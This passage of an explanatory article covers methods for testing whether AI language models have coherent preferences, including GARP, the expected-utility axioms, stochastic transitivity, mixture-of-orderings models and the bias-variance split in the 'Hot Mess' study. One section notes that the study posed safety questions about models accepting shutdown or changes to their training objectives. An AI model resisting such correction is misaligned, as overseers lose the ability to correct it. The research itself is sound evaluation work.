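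The critical cost efficiency index measures the size of the failure. For a given fraction e, X counts as preferred to Y only if Y would have cost no more than e times what the system spent on X. The index is the largest e at which the purchases are still consistent. In the example, the system spent 10 each time, and the bundle it rejected cost 8. The two comparisons contradict each other, but they count only when e is above 0.8, so the index is 0.8.

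Andrews points out that the index can equal 1 even when the choices violate GARP. This happens when a comparison depends on a rejected bundle that cost exactly as much as the chosen one, because any reduction in e removes the comparison. Drawing prices at random from a continuous range makes such ties almost impossible.

Andrews describes a 2023 study by Chen and colleagues that gave this test to GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old. The tasks covered risk, payments at different times, sharing with others, and food. The average index was above 0.997 in every domain, higher than for people in comparable experiments. But each task involved only two goods and fairly few budgets.

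The test is easy to pass when there are few budgets. Suppose a chooser picks a random point on each of the two budget lines in the example. It violates GARP only if it buys less than 3⅓ units of the cheaper good both times, which happens with probability ⅓ × ⅓ = 1/9. A random chooser would therefore pass eight times in nine, and its average index would be about 0.98. With ten separate pairs like this, it would still pass all ten comparisons 31% of the time. Chen and colleagues used a more demanding design, and Andrews accepts that their test had enough power for their purposes. Still, a score close to 1 means little unless it is compared with what random choices would score on the same budgets.

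Having only two goods also limits the test, because purchases that pass every comparison between two budgets then automatically pass the whole test. With three or more goods, a system can pass every such comparison and still have a cycle of three or more purchases. Andrews suggests that richer tests would be more informative, and they are practical because a language model can answer far more questions than a human subject.

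### Choices under risk

The options in a test can also be lotteries, such as a 50% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of nothing. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms set out what consistency requires here. Two of them are completeness and transitivity, and the others are:

- **Continuity:** if the chooser prefers A to B and B to C, there is some lottery between A and C that it finds exactly as good as B.
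- **Independence:** if the chooser prefers A to B, it also prefers a lottery with probability p of A and 1 − p of C to one with probability p of B and 1 − p of C, whatever C is and for any p above 0.

Preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if the chooser acts as if it maximises expected utility, which is the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

A system violates independence if, for example, it prefers a certain $50 to an 80% chance of $70 but prefers a 20% chance of $70 to a 25% chance of $50. The second choice is the first with every chance of winning divided by four. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies that u(50) is greater than 0.8 × u(70). The second implies that 0.2 × u(70) is greater than 0.25 × u(50), and multiplying by four gives 0.8 × u(70) greater than u(50), which contradicts the first result. An ordering of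 the four lotteries can fit both choices, since two choices between separate pairs can't form a cycle, but no expected-utility function can.

Continuity is harder to test. Andrews notes that continuity conditions place no restriction on a finite collection of options, because there could always be an untried lottery that the system finds exactly as good as B.

Andrews reports that Tak and colleagues (2026) tested language models against the four axioms and found widespread violations. Models that wrote more reasoning before they answered complied substantially better. Reasoning may make preferences more stable, or it may help with arithmetic, since a model that calculates the average payout of each gamble and picks the larger one will satisfy every axiom. Testing models on lotteries over outcomes without a price, such as different kinds of work, could help separate the two explanations.

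Mazeika and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion with a different measure. They used each model's choices to estimate a score for each lottery, then compared it with the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' scores. The average gap between the two was smaller in models with higher MMLU results (r = −0.87). The trend was weaker (r = −0.68) when models had to infer the probabilities themselves, for instance when comparing a Democratic victory in the 2028 US presidential election with victories by individual candidates.

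The two findings are compatible, since the average error can be small even when many individual choices violate the axioms. The measures also make different assumptions. Expected-utility theory infers the gaps between utilities from choices between lotteries, while a Thurstone model infers them from how often the answers vary. A system could satisfy all four axioms and still show an error on the second measure if its answers varied in a way the Thurstone model doesn't allow.

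### Adding a third option

A system that ranks every pair consistently may still choose differently when given a longer list. The menu test checks whether adding a third option reverses the choice between the first two.

*Detecting Inconsistency in AI Agents*, the documentation for the PrefGraph software package, gives an example from GPT-4o mini. The model had to decide what to do with a job applicant who had five years of Python experience but none with distributed systems. It chose "phone screen" when the only other option was "hold", but chose "hold" when automatic rejection was added to the list.

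The full test covered five kinds of workplace decision, each with ten cases and five system prompts, for 250 combinations. In each combination, the model chose one action from each of the ten possible pairs of five actions and from each of five sets of three. At temperature zero, these 15 choices fitted a single ranking in 92% of the combinations for handling alerts and 74% of those for screening applicants. Random choices would do so about once in 2,000 attempts. There were 37 reversals across the 1,250 sets of three, 15 of them in screening applicants.

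PrefGraph attributes most of the hiring reversals to the compromise effect, a tendency to choose the middle option on a list. But the extra option may also change what the others mean. Without a "reject" option, "hold" is the only way to turn an applicant down, but once "reject" is added, "hold" means keeping the applicant under consideration. The evidence is limited because it comes from one small model, which also wrote the test cases.

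### Measuring consistency from token probabilities

Counting reversals misses changes that are too small to alter the choice. Buchanan and Foster can detect them in open-weight models by reading the probabilities of the permitted letters. They define six indices, each with a maximum of 1:

| Index | What it checks | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with one of the permitted letters | Total probability of those letters |
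| Reflexivity | The same portfolio is equally likely under either letter | 1 minus the difference between the two probabilities, after scaling them to add up to 1 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and lower risk is more likely | 1 or 0 |
| Transitivity | The third choice matches the one implied by the first two | 1 or 0 |
| Continuity | The preference switches as a worse portfolio gradually becomes a better one | 1 or 0 |
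| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 2 / (1 + exp(\|D\|)), where D is the change in log-odds |

Suppose a model picks portfolio X with 80% probability and portfolio Y with 20%, so the odds of X against Y are 4 to 1. After the experimenter adds a clearly worse portfolio Z, the model picks X with 60% probability, Y with 30% and Z with 10%. The odds of X against Y are now 2 to 1, so D = ln 4 − ln 2 = 0.69 and the index is 2/(1 + 2) = 0.67. The model still prefers X, so a test that counts reversals would detect no inconsistency.

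This index and the one for reflexivity depend on the temperature. At a temperature of 2 instead of 1, the same model would score 0.83, because a higher temperature brings all the odds closer to even. Its scores for monotonicity and transitivity would not change, since they depend only on which option is more likely. The two temperature-dependent indices are therefore comparable only between models tested at the same temperature.

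Some of the indices measure less than their names suggest. The completeness index measures whether the model follows the answer format, which it could do without having any preferences. The continuity index checks a limited number of points between the worse and the better portfolio, so it can't distinguish a smooth change of preference from a sudden jump between two of those points.

Buchanan and Foster found that their twelve models satisfied monotonicity, transitivity and continuity perfectly or almost perfectly, and consistently did worst on reflexivity and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The order in which a model ranked the portfolios was fairly stable, but the strength of its preferences changed with the position of the options and the presence of a worse alternative. These changes affect which portfolio the model picks only when two options are close to equal. One ordering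 therefore predicts the model's choice well for most pairs, but a single set of utilities does not predict how often the model will make that choice.

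## Separating incoherence from noise

Suppose an assistant ranks three jobs A, B, C but chooses with some randomness, picking A over B in 60% of trials and B over C in 60%. In the Bradley-Terry model, odds multiply along the ranking, so two steps at 1.5 to 1 make 2.25 to 1, and the assistant should pick A over C in 69% of trials. If a researcher asks each question once, the cycle A over B, B over C, C over A has a probability of 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.31 = 0.11, and its reverse has 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.69 = 0.11. The researcher will therefore see a cycle about 22% of the time, not much less than the 25% expected from coin tosses.

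Repeating the questions removes most of these false cycles. If the researcher asks each question 25 times and counts the majority answer, a cycle appears about 4% of the time. With 101 answers per pair, it appears less than once in a thousand attempts. But repeats don't help if the assistant is exactly indifferent between all three jobs. The majorities then form a cycle 25% of the time with any odd number of answers per pair, which rules out ties. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, warn that when choices are close to 50-50, small samples can produce very high false-alarm rates.

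### A pattern that simple noise cannot produce

Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if A beats B at least half the time and B beats C at least half the time, A beats C at a rate no lower than the larger of those two rates. The assistant above meets this condition, because 69% is more than 60%. Any system that has one score per option and adds noise drawn independently from the same distribution for every option also meets it. The gap between the scores of A and C is at least as large as either of the other two gaps, and a larger gap means a higher win rate.

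Now suppose A beats B at a rate of 0.8, B beats C at 0.8, and A beats C at only 0.4. The condition requires a rate of at least 0.8 for A over C, so the deficit is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. With 40 answers per pair, a rate of 0.4 means A won 16 times against C. If the true rate were 0.8, the probability of 16 or fewer wins would be less than one in a million, so sampling noise is not a plausible explanation.

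Chawla and colleagues looked for such deficits in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit (from the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars), which of two US cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Each task had 50 items and therefore 1,225 pairs. Every pair appeared repeatedly in four wordings and both orders, with randomly chosen letters as labels.

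The researchers sorted the items by their average win rate and averaged the deficit over all 19,600 triples. Even a perfectly ordered system would show some deficit, because measured rates vary by chance. To estimate how much, they fitted a curve that converts the gap between two items' average win rates into a probability of winning. The curve had to give 50% for a gap of zero and never fall as the gap grew, but it could otherwise take any shape. They then used it to simulate 1,000 sets of answers, with the same number of answers per pair as in the real data, and calculated the deficit in each. This is a bootstrap test in which the curve represents the null hypothesis of one ordering plus noise.

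The real deficit was significantly larger than the simulated ones for nearly every combination of model and task. Chawla and colleagues repeated the test for each wording and presentation order, and every result was significant at the 5% level. In one example, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

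The excess over the simulations varied greatly. For OLMo 3 7B on the Moral Machine dilemmas, it was typically 9.2 percentage points per triple. For Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations, it was 0.02 points, which is statistically significant but makes no practical difference.

### Several orderings in one model

A cycle can also arise from orderings that are each coherent. Suppose that on each trial a system follows ABC, BCA or CAB, with equal probability. A beats B in ABC and CAB, B beats C in ABC and BCA, and C beats A in BCA and CAB. Each of these three preferences therefore holds in two thirds of trials, and the majorities form a cycle. When this happens in group voting, it is called Condorcet's paradox.

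Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate this with an academic adviser whose student offers her a choice of two meeting places each time. She always picks the one closer to where she is teaching, but she teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, so her choices form a cycle.

Chawla and colleagues propose that language models behave similarly because they learn from text by millions of people with conflicting values. They fitted a mixture model with up to five orderings:

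P(i over j) = Σₖ πₖ [αₖ/2 + (1 − αₖ) σ(θᵢₖ − θⱼₖ)].

Here πₖ is the share of answers that come from ordering k, θᵢₖ is item i's score in that ordering, and αₖ is the share of that ordering's answers that amount to a coin toss. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)) turns a gap in scores into a probability. The researchers included αₖ because models often refuse hard comparisons and sometimes state that they are picking at random.

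The effective number of orderings, exp(−Σ πₖ ln πₖ), summarises the result, where πₖ is the share of ordering k. Two orderings with equal shares give 2, while shares of 90% and 10% give only 1.4. The asterisks mark fits that converged poorly, so their estimates are unreliable.

| Model | Moral Machine | Half-lives | Jokes | Cities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 14B | 4.89 | 4.08 | 1.64* | 2.99 |
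| GPT-OSS 20B | 3.86 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2.18 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.12 | 1.00 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 2.43 | 1.00 | 3.49* | 4.86 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 2.81* | 4.48 | 1.88 | 3.03 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 2.85 | 2.97* | 1.00 | 1.11 |

Fifteen of the 24 fits that remain after excluding the four poor ones have an effective number above 1.5. The highest values are close to the limit of five, and in simulations the method recovered five orderings less reliably than smaller numbers.

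Eight of the fits needed only one ordering, yet the bootstrap test found excess deficits in the same data. For OLMo 3 7B on half-lives, the excess was 7.7 percentage points. These results are hard to reconcile because one ordering with coin tosses satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Either the fit missed some orderings, as happened in simulations when coin tosses dominated, or something other than a mixture caused the deficits.

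The researchers also held out a fifth of the pairs at a time and checked how well each choice model predicted them. The mixture usually did at least as well as a single ordering, with the largest gains on the Moral Machine dilemmas and half-lives. Gains on jokes and cities were small or absent. The researchers attribute this to those fits being close to a single ordering, but their own estimates are well above one ordering for five of the seven models on jokes and four on cities. The additional orderings may therefore do little to improve predictions of choices in those tasks.

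The meaning of an ordering also depends on the task. DeepSeek-R1 14B put Denver, the 19th-largest US city, third in two orderings that supplied 41% of its answers, but 41st in its main one. Since the question has a correct answer, this looks like confusion about Denver. Chawla and colleagues instead interpret the moral and humour results as plural values. They fitted the same model to many people's answers to the Moral Machine dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favoured law-abiding, high-status people such as doctors. They acknowledge that no independent evidence confirms the AI models' orderings, and suggest looking for them in the models' written reasoning or internal representations.

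### Other explanations for the deficits

The bootstrap test rules out a single ordering with the same kind of noise for every option, but some options may be noisier than others. A vague job description might seem attractive on one trial and dull on the next, while a precise one gets about the same score every time. Suppose A, B and C have mean scores of 2, 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. The Thurstone formula gives 92% for A over B, 63% for B over C and 74% for A over C. There is a single ordering, but strong stochastic transitivity fails by 18 percentage points because C's score varies much more than the others.

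The appendices of Chawla and colleagues do not address this. Their null hypothesis applies one curve to every pair, and their limitations mention correlated noise but not unequal noise. A modified test could use moderate stochastic transitivity, which requires the rate of choosing A over C to be at least the smaller of the other two rates, rather than the larger. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* uses this condition to classify worms' odour choices. Thurstone's normally distributed scores always satisfy it, even when the variances differ. A's lead over C is the sum of A's lead over B and B's lead over C, while the standard deviation of the difference between A and C can't exceed the sum of the other two standard deviations. Measured in standard deviations, A's lead over C is therefore at least as large as the smaller of the other two leads. In the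 example, the rate of choosing A over C is 74%, which is above the smaller of the other two rates, 63%.

If the measured rates are accurate, GPT-OSS 20B's choices between the athlete, the executive and the old woman would fail even this weaker condition. But this is one of 19,600 triples, and the paper does not report how common such cases are.

A model could also show a deficit because it answers at random on only some pairs. Suppose it has a clear ordering A, B, C and usually picks the better option 90% of the time, but treats the choice between A and C as so objectionable that it answers at random. It would pick A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, and A over C 50% of the time. The mixture model would not represent this well, because it assumes that each ordering's share of random answers is the same on every pair.

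Position bias complicates the tests within one presentation order, where the item with the lower number in the researchers' list always comes first (or always second). Suppose a model ranks C above B and B above A, with gaps of 1 on the log-odds scale, and appearing first adds 1.5 to an item's log-odds of being picked. If A appears before B and C, and B appears before C, the model picks A over B, B over C and C over A, each 62% of the time, so its choices form a cycle even though it has a single underlying ranking.

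Averaging the two orders removes the cycle, giving C over A at 80% and the other two steps at 65%. The main analysis by Chawla and colleagues averages the orders, but it also combines four wordings that might lead to different rankings. Testing each wording separately, with both orders averaged, would deal with both order effects and differences between wordings, but the paper reports no results for this.

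### Weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality

Weak stochastic transitivity requires only that if a system chooses A over B at least half the time and B over C at least half the time, it also chooses A over C at least half the time. If this fails, the majority choices form a cycle or include a tie that no ranking fits. No Thurstone model can then reproduce the choice rates, even with unequal variances, but a mixture of orderings still can.

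The triangle inequality tests for such a mixture:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Suppose A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time. Orderings that put B above A then have a total weight of 10%, and so do those that put C above B. The remaining 80% or more must put A above B and B above C, so A must beat C at least 80% of the time. A rate of 70% would violate the inequality. Regenwetter and colleagues explain that with up to five options, some mixture of orderings fits the data exactly if every triple satisfies the inequality. With more options, further conditions must also hold.

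| How the answers arise | A over B | B over C | A over C | Strong | Weak | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One ordering, equal noise | 60% | 60% | 69% | holds | holds | holds |
| One ordering, unequal noise | 92% | 63% | 74% | fails | holds | holds |
| Three equally likely orderings | 67% | 67% | 33% | fails | fails | holds |
| One ordering, coin toss for A against C | 90% | 90% | 50% | fails | fails | fails |
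| The example with a deficit of 0.4 | 80% | 80% | 40% | fails | fails | fails |

In the coin-toss example, weak stochastic transitivity fails because C ties with A and A beats B, but C loses to B. A failure of the triangle inequality rules out a pure mixture of orderings, but it does not prove that any preference is cyclic, as the same example shows. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) compares two ways of analysing such data, and later work on risky choice credits Birnbaum with raising the possibility of mixtures with response errors. If errors are more common on some pairs than others, even a single ordering can produce choices that violate the inequality.

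Psychologists have argued about the distinction between incoherence and noise since 1969, when Amos Tversky reported intransitive choices between gambles. The gambles ran from A, a 7/24 chance of $5.00, to E, an 11/24 chance of $4.00. Someone who ignores small differences in probability will choose the larger prize in each neighbouring pair, taking A over B, B over C, and so on. But the difference in probability between A and E is too large to ignore, so the same person chooses E over A, completing a cycle without any noise.

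Tversky asked eight students to choose between each pair 20 times and took the majority choice as the preference. According to Regenwetter and colleagues, a corrected analysis in 1985 found only one statistically significant violation of weak stochastic transitivity in his data. They also tested 107 data sets from other experiments, in which the choices came from groups of people. Twelve violated the triangle inequality, but only four did so significantly, about as many as a 5% error rate would produce. The dispute has continued. In *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor fitted a model to six replications of Tversky's experiment and found that many individuals predictably violated weak stochastic transitivity.

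People's choices can also vary without their preferences being cyclic. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* applied the triangle inequality to the choices of patients with damage to part of the frontal lobe. Their choices varied from trial to trial but remained transitive.

In *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) gave Tversky's gambles and similar ones to 20 open models, all released in 2025 or earlier. They read the probabilities of the two answers directly, so sampling noise could not affect the results, and averaged them across both orders. Each test covered five gambles, and a model failed if any triple violated the condition. At a temperature of 1, the models passed about 74% of the tests for weak stochastic transitivity and 89% of those for the triangle inequality.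 A mixture of orderings could therefore account for many of the majority cycles, but not all the violations. Of the cycles, 222 followed the direction of Tversky's rule and 108 followed the opposite direction.

The triangle inequality is easy to satisfy when choices are close to random, because it always holds if all three rates lie between one third and two thirds. Raising the temperature moves rates towards 50%. For instance, doubling it turns rates of 90%, 90% and 70% into 75%, 75% and 60%, which pass the test even though the model still favours the same option in every pair. Song and colleagues found that the average number of passes rose from 25.2 out of 30 at a temperature of 0.2 to 28.1 at 2.0, and they attribute the rise to this effect rather than to greater coherence. The number of passes for weak stochastic transitivity did not change systematically.

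### What a 50-50 split can mean

Suppose a model chooses between paying for 1,000 malaria nets and restoring a library, and picks each half the time. It may be indifferent, valuing the two equally. Its preferences may be incomplete, meaning it cannot rank such different goods. It may always pick whichever option comes first, or pick at random regardless of the options' content. It may also have a mixture of preference orderings, half strongly favouring the nets and half strongly favouring the library.

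A system can be indifferent between two options and still have a coherent preference ordering, but not if it can't compare them. Regenwetter and colleagues object to forced choice partly because it hides both indifference and the inability to compare.

Position bias is the easiest cause to identify, because the system still picks the same position after the experimenter swaps the options. The experimenter can investigate the other causes by slightly improving one option, for example by raising the number of nets to 1,050 (A+). Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

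| Cause of the split between A and B | A+ against A | A+ against B |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference | A+ wins more often | A+ wins equally often |
| No preference either way | A+ wins more often | close to 50-50 |
| Strong position bias | position decides | position decides |
| Random picking | close to 50-50 | close to 50-50 |
| Opposed orderings | A+ wins more often | close to 50-50 |

An indifferent chooser values A and B equally, so if it prefers A+, an improved version of A, to A, it must prefer A+ to B by the same amount. If A+ beats A 75% of the time, it should also beat B 75% of the time, apart from sampling error. About 30 answers give an 80% chance of distinguishing 75% from 50%. The improvement must be large enough for the model to notice, because otherwise every cause except position bias gives an even split in both comparisons.

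The test can't distinguish a missing preference from a mixture of opposed orderings, since both leave A+ and B close to 50-50. Allowing "no preference" as an answer may help. Reading the model's reasoning may also help, because a mixture should produce confident arguments for the nets in some samples and for the library in others. Larger improvements are informative too. If the choice still splits evenly when A+ offers 2,000 or 10,000 nets, a mixture could explain this only if half the orderings ranked the library above that many nets.

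### Repeats, testing and statistical power

A researcher should first collect repeated answers to each pair in fresh conversations, with the options in both orders and at the temperature people will use. Showing a model its earlier answers can make its choices less consistent. When Song and colleagues showed 12 models their ten most recent choices, the average number of passes for weak stochastic transitivity fell from 22.7 to 11.1 out of 30. Results also varied widely with the sequence of questions. In the most extreme case, Llama 2 13B Base passed anywhere from 0 to 30 of the tests for the triangle inequality.

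At temperature zero, a model that answers immediately always gives its more likely answer, which hides noise but doesn't remove incoherence. A model with an equal mixture of the orderings ABC, BCA and CAB would choose A over B, B over C and C over A on every run, because each of those answers has a probability of two thirds. The contradictions in PrefGraph's workplace tests also appeared at temperature zero. At a temperature of 0.7, only 8% to 12% of the lists got different answers across 20 repeats, so most of the model's choices were stable even where they conflicted.

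The next step is to fit a single ordering and simulate answers from it, with the same number of repeats as in the real data, to provide a noise baseline. Fitting one version with equal noise and another in which noise varies between options is worthwhile, because a deficit that only the equal-noise version fails to reproduce is weak evidence of incoherence. The researcher can then compare the real answers with the baseline on strong stochastic transitivity, weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality.

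A test can find no significant violation in an incoherent system if the sample is too small. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) reverses the usual test by initially assuming that weak stochastic transitivity fails. The test statistic is twice the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, with the likelihood of the data under the best-fitting rates overall divided by their likelihood under the best-fitting rates that violate the condition. A value above 4.23 supports weak stochastic transitivity at the 5% level. If the observed rates were exactly 60%, 60% and 69%, the statistic would be about 0.08 times the number of answers per pair, so it would take 53 answers per pair to exceed 4.23.

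With more than three options, Toyoda bases the test on the triple that comes closest to violating the condition. Every triple has to pass, so the threshold stays at 4.23 however many there are, but a single near-tie can prevent a system from passing. In simulations with 100 to 900 answers per pair, the test detected transitivity more often as the number of answers grew and as the rates moved away from 50%. It requires the same number of answers for every pair, so it does not suit adaptive designs, which concentrate on close comparisons.

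A search for violations must correct for the number of triples. Fifty options form 19,600 triples, and testing each at the 5% level could produce up to 980 false alarms. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by 19,600, which greatly reduces statistical power, the chance of detecting a real violation. The alternative is to calculate one statistic for all the triples and compare it with the simulations, as Chawla and colleagues did with the average deficit. This also accounts for the overlap between triples, since each of the 1,225 pairs belongs to 48 of them.

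The number of cycles is a poor guide to how far a system's preferences are from a consistent ordering, because many cycles can share one reversed pair. Regenwetter and colleagues give the example of a ranking of 102 options with one reversed pair. If the two options are two places apart, the reversal creates one cycle of three options, but if they are the top and bottom options, it creates 100.

The number of answers needed depends on the size of the violation and the number of tests. Suppose A clearly beats B and B clearly beats C, but A beats C only 40% of the time. To have an 80% chance of showing that this last rate is below one half, a researcher needs about 150 answers if this is the only triple tested. With the Bonferroni correction for 19,600 triples, the number rises to about 725 per pair, or almost 900,000 answers in total. A two-stage design needs fewer answers. The researcher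 uses a small first sample to find the 20 most suspicious triples, then tests only those with about 330 new answers per pair. The 20 triples contain at most 60 pairs, so the second stage takes at most about 20,000 new answers. It must not reuse answers from the first sample, because noise in that sample will have made some of the triples look suspicious.

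## Splitting errors into repeated mistakes and erratic ones

The tests for an ordering treat variation between runs as noise. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead count that variation as incoherence. They ask a model the same question many times and split its total error into the part that repeats on every run and the part that changes from run to run.

### Bias, variance and error-incoherence

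A kitchen scale that shows 1,100 grams for every 1,000-gram bag of flour has a bias of 100 grams. One that shows 900 grams half the time and 1,100 grams the other half has no bias, because it is right on average, but its readings vary. Both scales have an average squared error of 100² = 10,000. In general,

Error = Bias² + Variance.

Error is the average squared distance between the answers and the correct one. Bias is the distance between the average answer and the correct one, and variance is the average squared distance between the answers and their own average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

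Error-incoherence = Variance / Error.

The share of error that comes from variance is 0 for the biased scale and 1 for the erratic one. For a set of questions, Hägele and colleagues divide the sum of the variances by the sum of the errors.

For a question with two possible answers, count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If a system is right in a share p of its runs, its average answer is p, and

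- Error = 1 − p
- Bias² = (1 − p)²
- Variance = p(1 − p).

The error-incoherence of a single two-answer question is the variance divided by the error, which equals p, the rate of correct answers. A system that is right 80% of the time on every question has a variance of 0.16 and an error of 0.20 on each, so it scores 0.8. A system that is always right on 80% of the questions and always wrong on the rest has the same accuracy but scores 0, because its answer to each question never changes.

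Error-incoherence can therefore rise as a system improves. If the system's accuracy on a question goes from 60% to 90%, the variance falls from 0.24 to 0.09, but error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. The system has become less erratic, but the score rises because the error from repeated mistakes has fallen by a larger proportion. At 100% accuracy, the score is undefined because there is no error to divide.

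The measure needs a known correct answer because bias is a distance from that answer. When a model chooses repeatedly between malaria nets and a library, a researcher can calculate how much its choices vary, but not how much of its error comes from that variation, because nobody has an answer key. Mistakes in an answer key also distort the score. If the key is wrong and the model gives the right answer every time, its measured bias will be large.

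### The logarithmic version

For multiple-choice questions, the main results in the paper use a logarithmic error in place of the squared one. It is the average of −ln f(y), where f(y) is the probability that a run gives to the correct answer y. This error also splits into two parts:

E[−ln f(y)] = D(y ‖ f̄) + E[D(f̄ ‖ f)].

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The distribution f comes from a single run, and f̄ is the average of the runs' log-probabilities, converted back into probabilities that add to 1. D(y ‖ f̄) corresponds to squared bias, and the other term is the variance. When a run yields only a letter, that letter gets a probability of 1 and the others get 0. The researchers add 10⁻¹² to every probability because the logarithm of 0 is infinite.

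Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026) show in *An Investigation of Model Coherence* that this version can give odd results. They ran the study's own code on four invented sets of nine answers to a three-option question. The last column gives the squared-error score for the same answers.

| Correct answer | Wrong answer B | Wrong answer C | Logarithmic score | Squared-error score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
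| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.889 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 0.997 | 0.578 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.940 | 0.500 |

Averaging the logarithms puts nearly all of f̄'s probability on the most common answer. If that answer is correct, the bias almost disappears and every mistake counts as variance, even if mistakes are rare. A model that is right eight times in nine gets the maximum score, slightly above one that spreads its answers evenly. Hägele and colleagues found similar trends with squared error, so the logarithm alone does not explain their results. However, the logarithm makes individual values hard to interpret.

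### The survey behind the hypothesis

The idea that more intelligent systems might be less coherent comes from a survey that Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, published in 2023. Four participants listed a total of 60 machine-learning models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five raters ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein did not tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and machine-learning models alike, entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

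The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed strongly about coherence. The instructions may partly explain this, since they asked raters to consider how well a single utility function explains the entity's behaviour, how well the behaviour fits a consistent set of goals, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A company that runs fifty unrelated businesses efficiently would score badly on the first criterion and well on the third. Sohl-Dickstein called the survey a pilot and noted that people may simply find it harder to see what a more intelligent creature is trying to do. The survey measured the beliefs of a small group of researchers, which are a reason to run experiments but weak evidence about how AI systems behave.

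### Models and tasks

Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family of open models with up to 32 billion parameters, all released in 2025. These models write out reasoning before they answer. The researchers collected at least 30 runs per question on three groups of tasks:

- **Multiple choice:** GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 5,700 questions from MMLU.
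- **Programming:** 500 real software problems from SWE-bench Verified, which the model tries to fix by running commands. Each program comes with unit tests, small automatic checks of whether the code works. The researchers apply the two-answer formula to every test, counting a pass as 1 and a failure as 0.
- **Safety questions:** questions about matters such as accepting shutdown or changes to the model's training objectives, with one answer labelled as the desired one.

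On GPQA and MMLU, the 30 runs used ten different sets of example questions in the prompt, with three runs per set. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from changes in the prompt, which count as changes of context rather than noise.

In the main multiple-choice results, the three commercial models stated a probability for each option, so they could express doubt without switching answers. The trends were similar when the models had to choose one letter.

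### Longer reasoning and more actions

The researchers sorted the questions by how long each model reasoned about them on average, divided them into equal groups, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. Error-incoherence rose with reasoning length across the frontier models and tasks. On SWE-bench it rose with the number of actions, and o3-mini had the lowest starting level and the steepest rise, while o4-mini started higher and rose less. The Qwen3 models showed nearly the same levels and slopes at every size, although the larger ones were more accurate.

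The researchers also asked the models some of the safety questions without answer options. These questions have no single correct reply, so they measured only the variance, after converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. With few exceptions, this variance was also higher for questions that led to longer reasoning.

Error-incoherence might be higher with longer reasoning because models reason longer on harder questions. Differences in accuracy don't explain the pattern, because accuracy was lower on the questions with long reasoning, and lower accuracy on a question lowers its error-incoherence. To control for difficulty, Hägele and colleagues split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs had clearly higher error-incoherence on both GPQA and SWE-bench, while accuracy was about the same in both halves.

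A LessWrong post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, suggests that longer runs could end in more varied answers because of how the questions are built, not because of the models. On many questions, a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the options, while a long one can lead to any of them.

The experiment with reasoning budgets is better evidence about cause and effect, because the researchers varied the amount of reasoning themselves. Larger budgets raised accuracy on GPQA and slightly lowered error-incoherence for every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long run is therefore a warning sign that the answer may be erratic, but the study provides no evidence that telling a model to reason for longer makes its answers erratic.

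Another post, *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, suggests that long runs go wrong mostly because the model loses track of information from early in the task. It proposes repeating that information just before the decision and checking whether the error disappears. The post has no data, but the test would help separate forgetting from other causes, such as values that give the wrong answer or a failure to look for information.

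Averaging several answers also lowers error-incoherence. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities in groups of up to 32. Variance was inversely proportional to group size, while bias stayed the same. If squared bias and variance are both 0.10, averaging four answers cuts the variance to 0.025 and the error-incoherence from 0.50 to 0.20. The method suits answers better than actions, because an agent can't average away an action it has already taken, such as deleting a file.

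### Larger models

To study the effect of model size, the researchers grouped the MMLU questions by how long the largest Qwen3 model reasoned about them. Larger models were more accurate in every group. As models grew, error-incoherence fell on the easiest questions and rose on the hardest, though Hägele and colleagues describe the rise as noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell more slowly on hard questions, so it made up a growing share of the error there.

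Gemma 3 showed a similar pattern, with a slight rise on the hardest questions. Llama 3 showed no such rise on MMLU. On GPQA, error-incoherence on the hardest questions tended to increase with model size in all three families. In a regression on the Qwen3 results, reasoning length predicted error-incoherence better than model size did.

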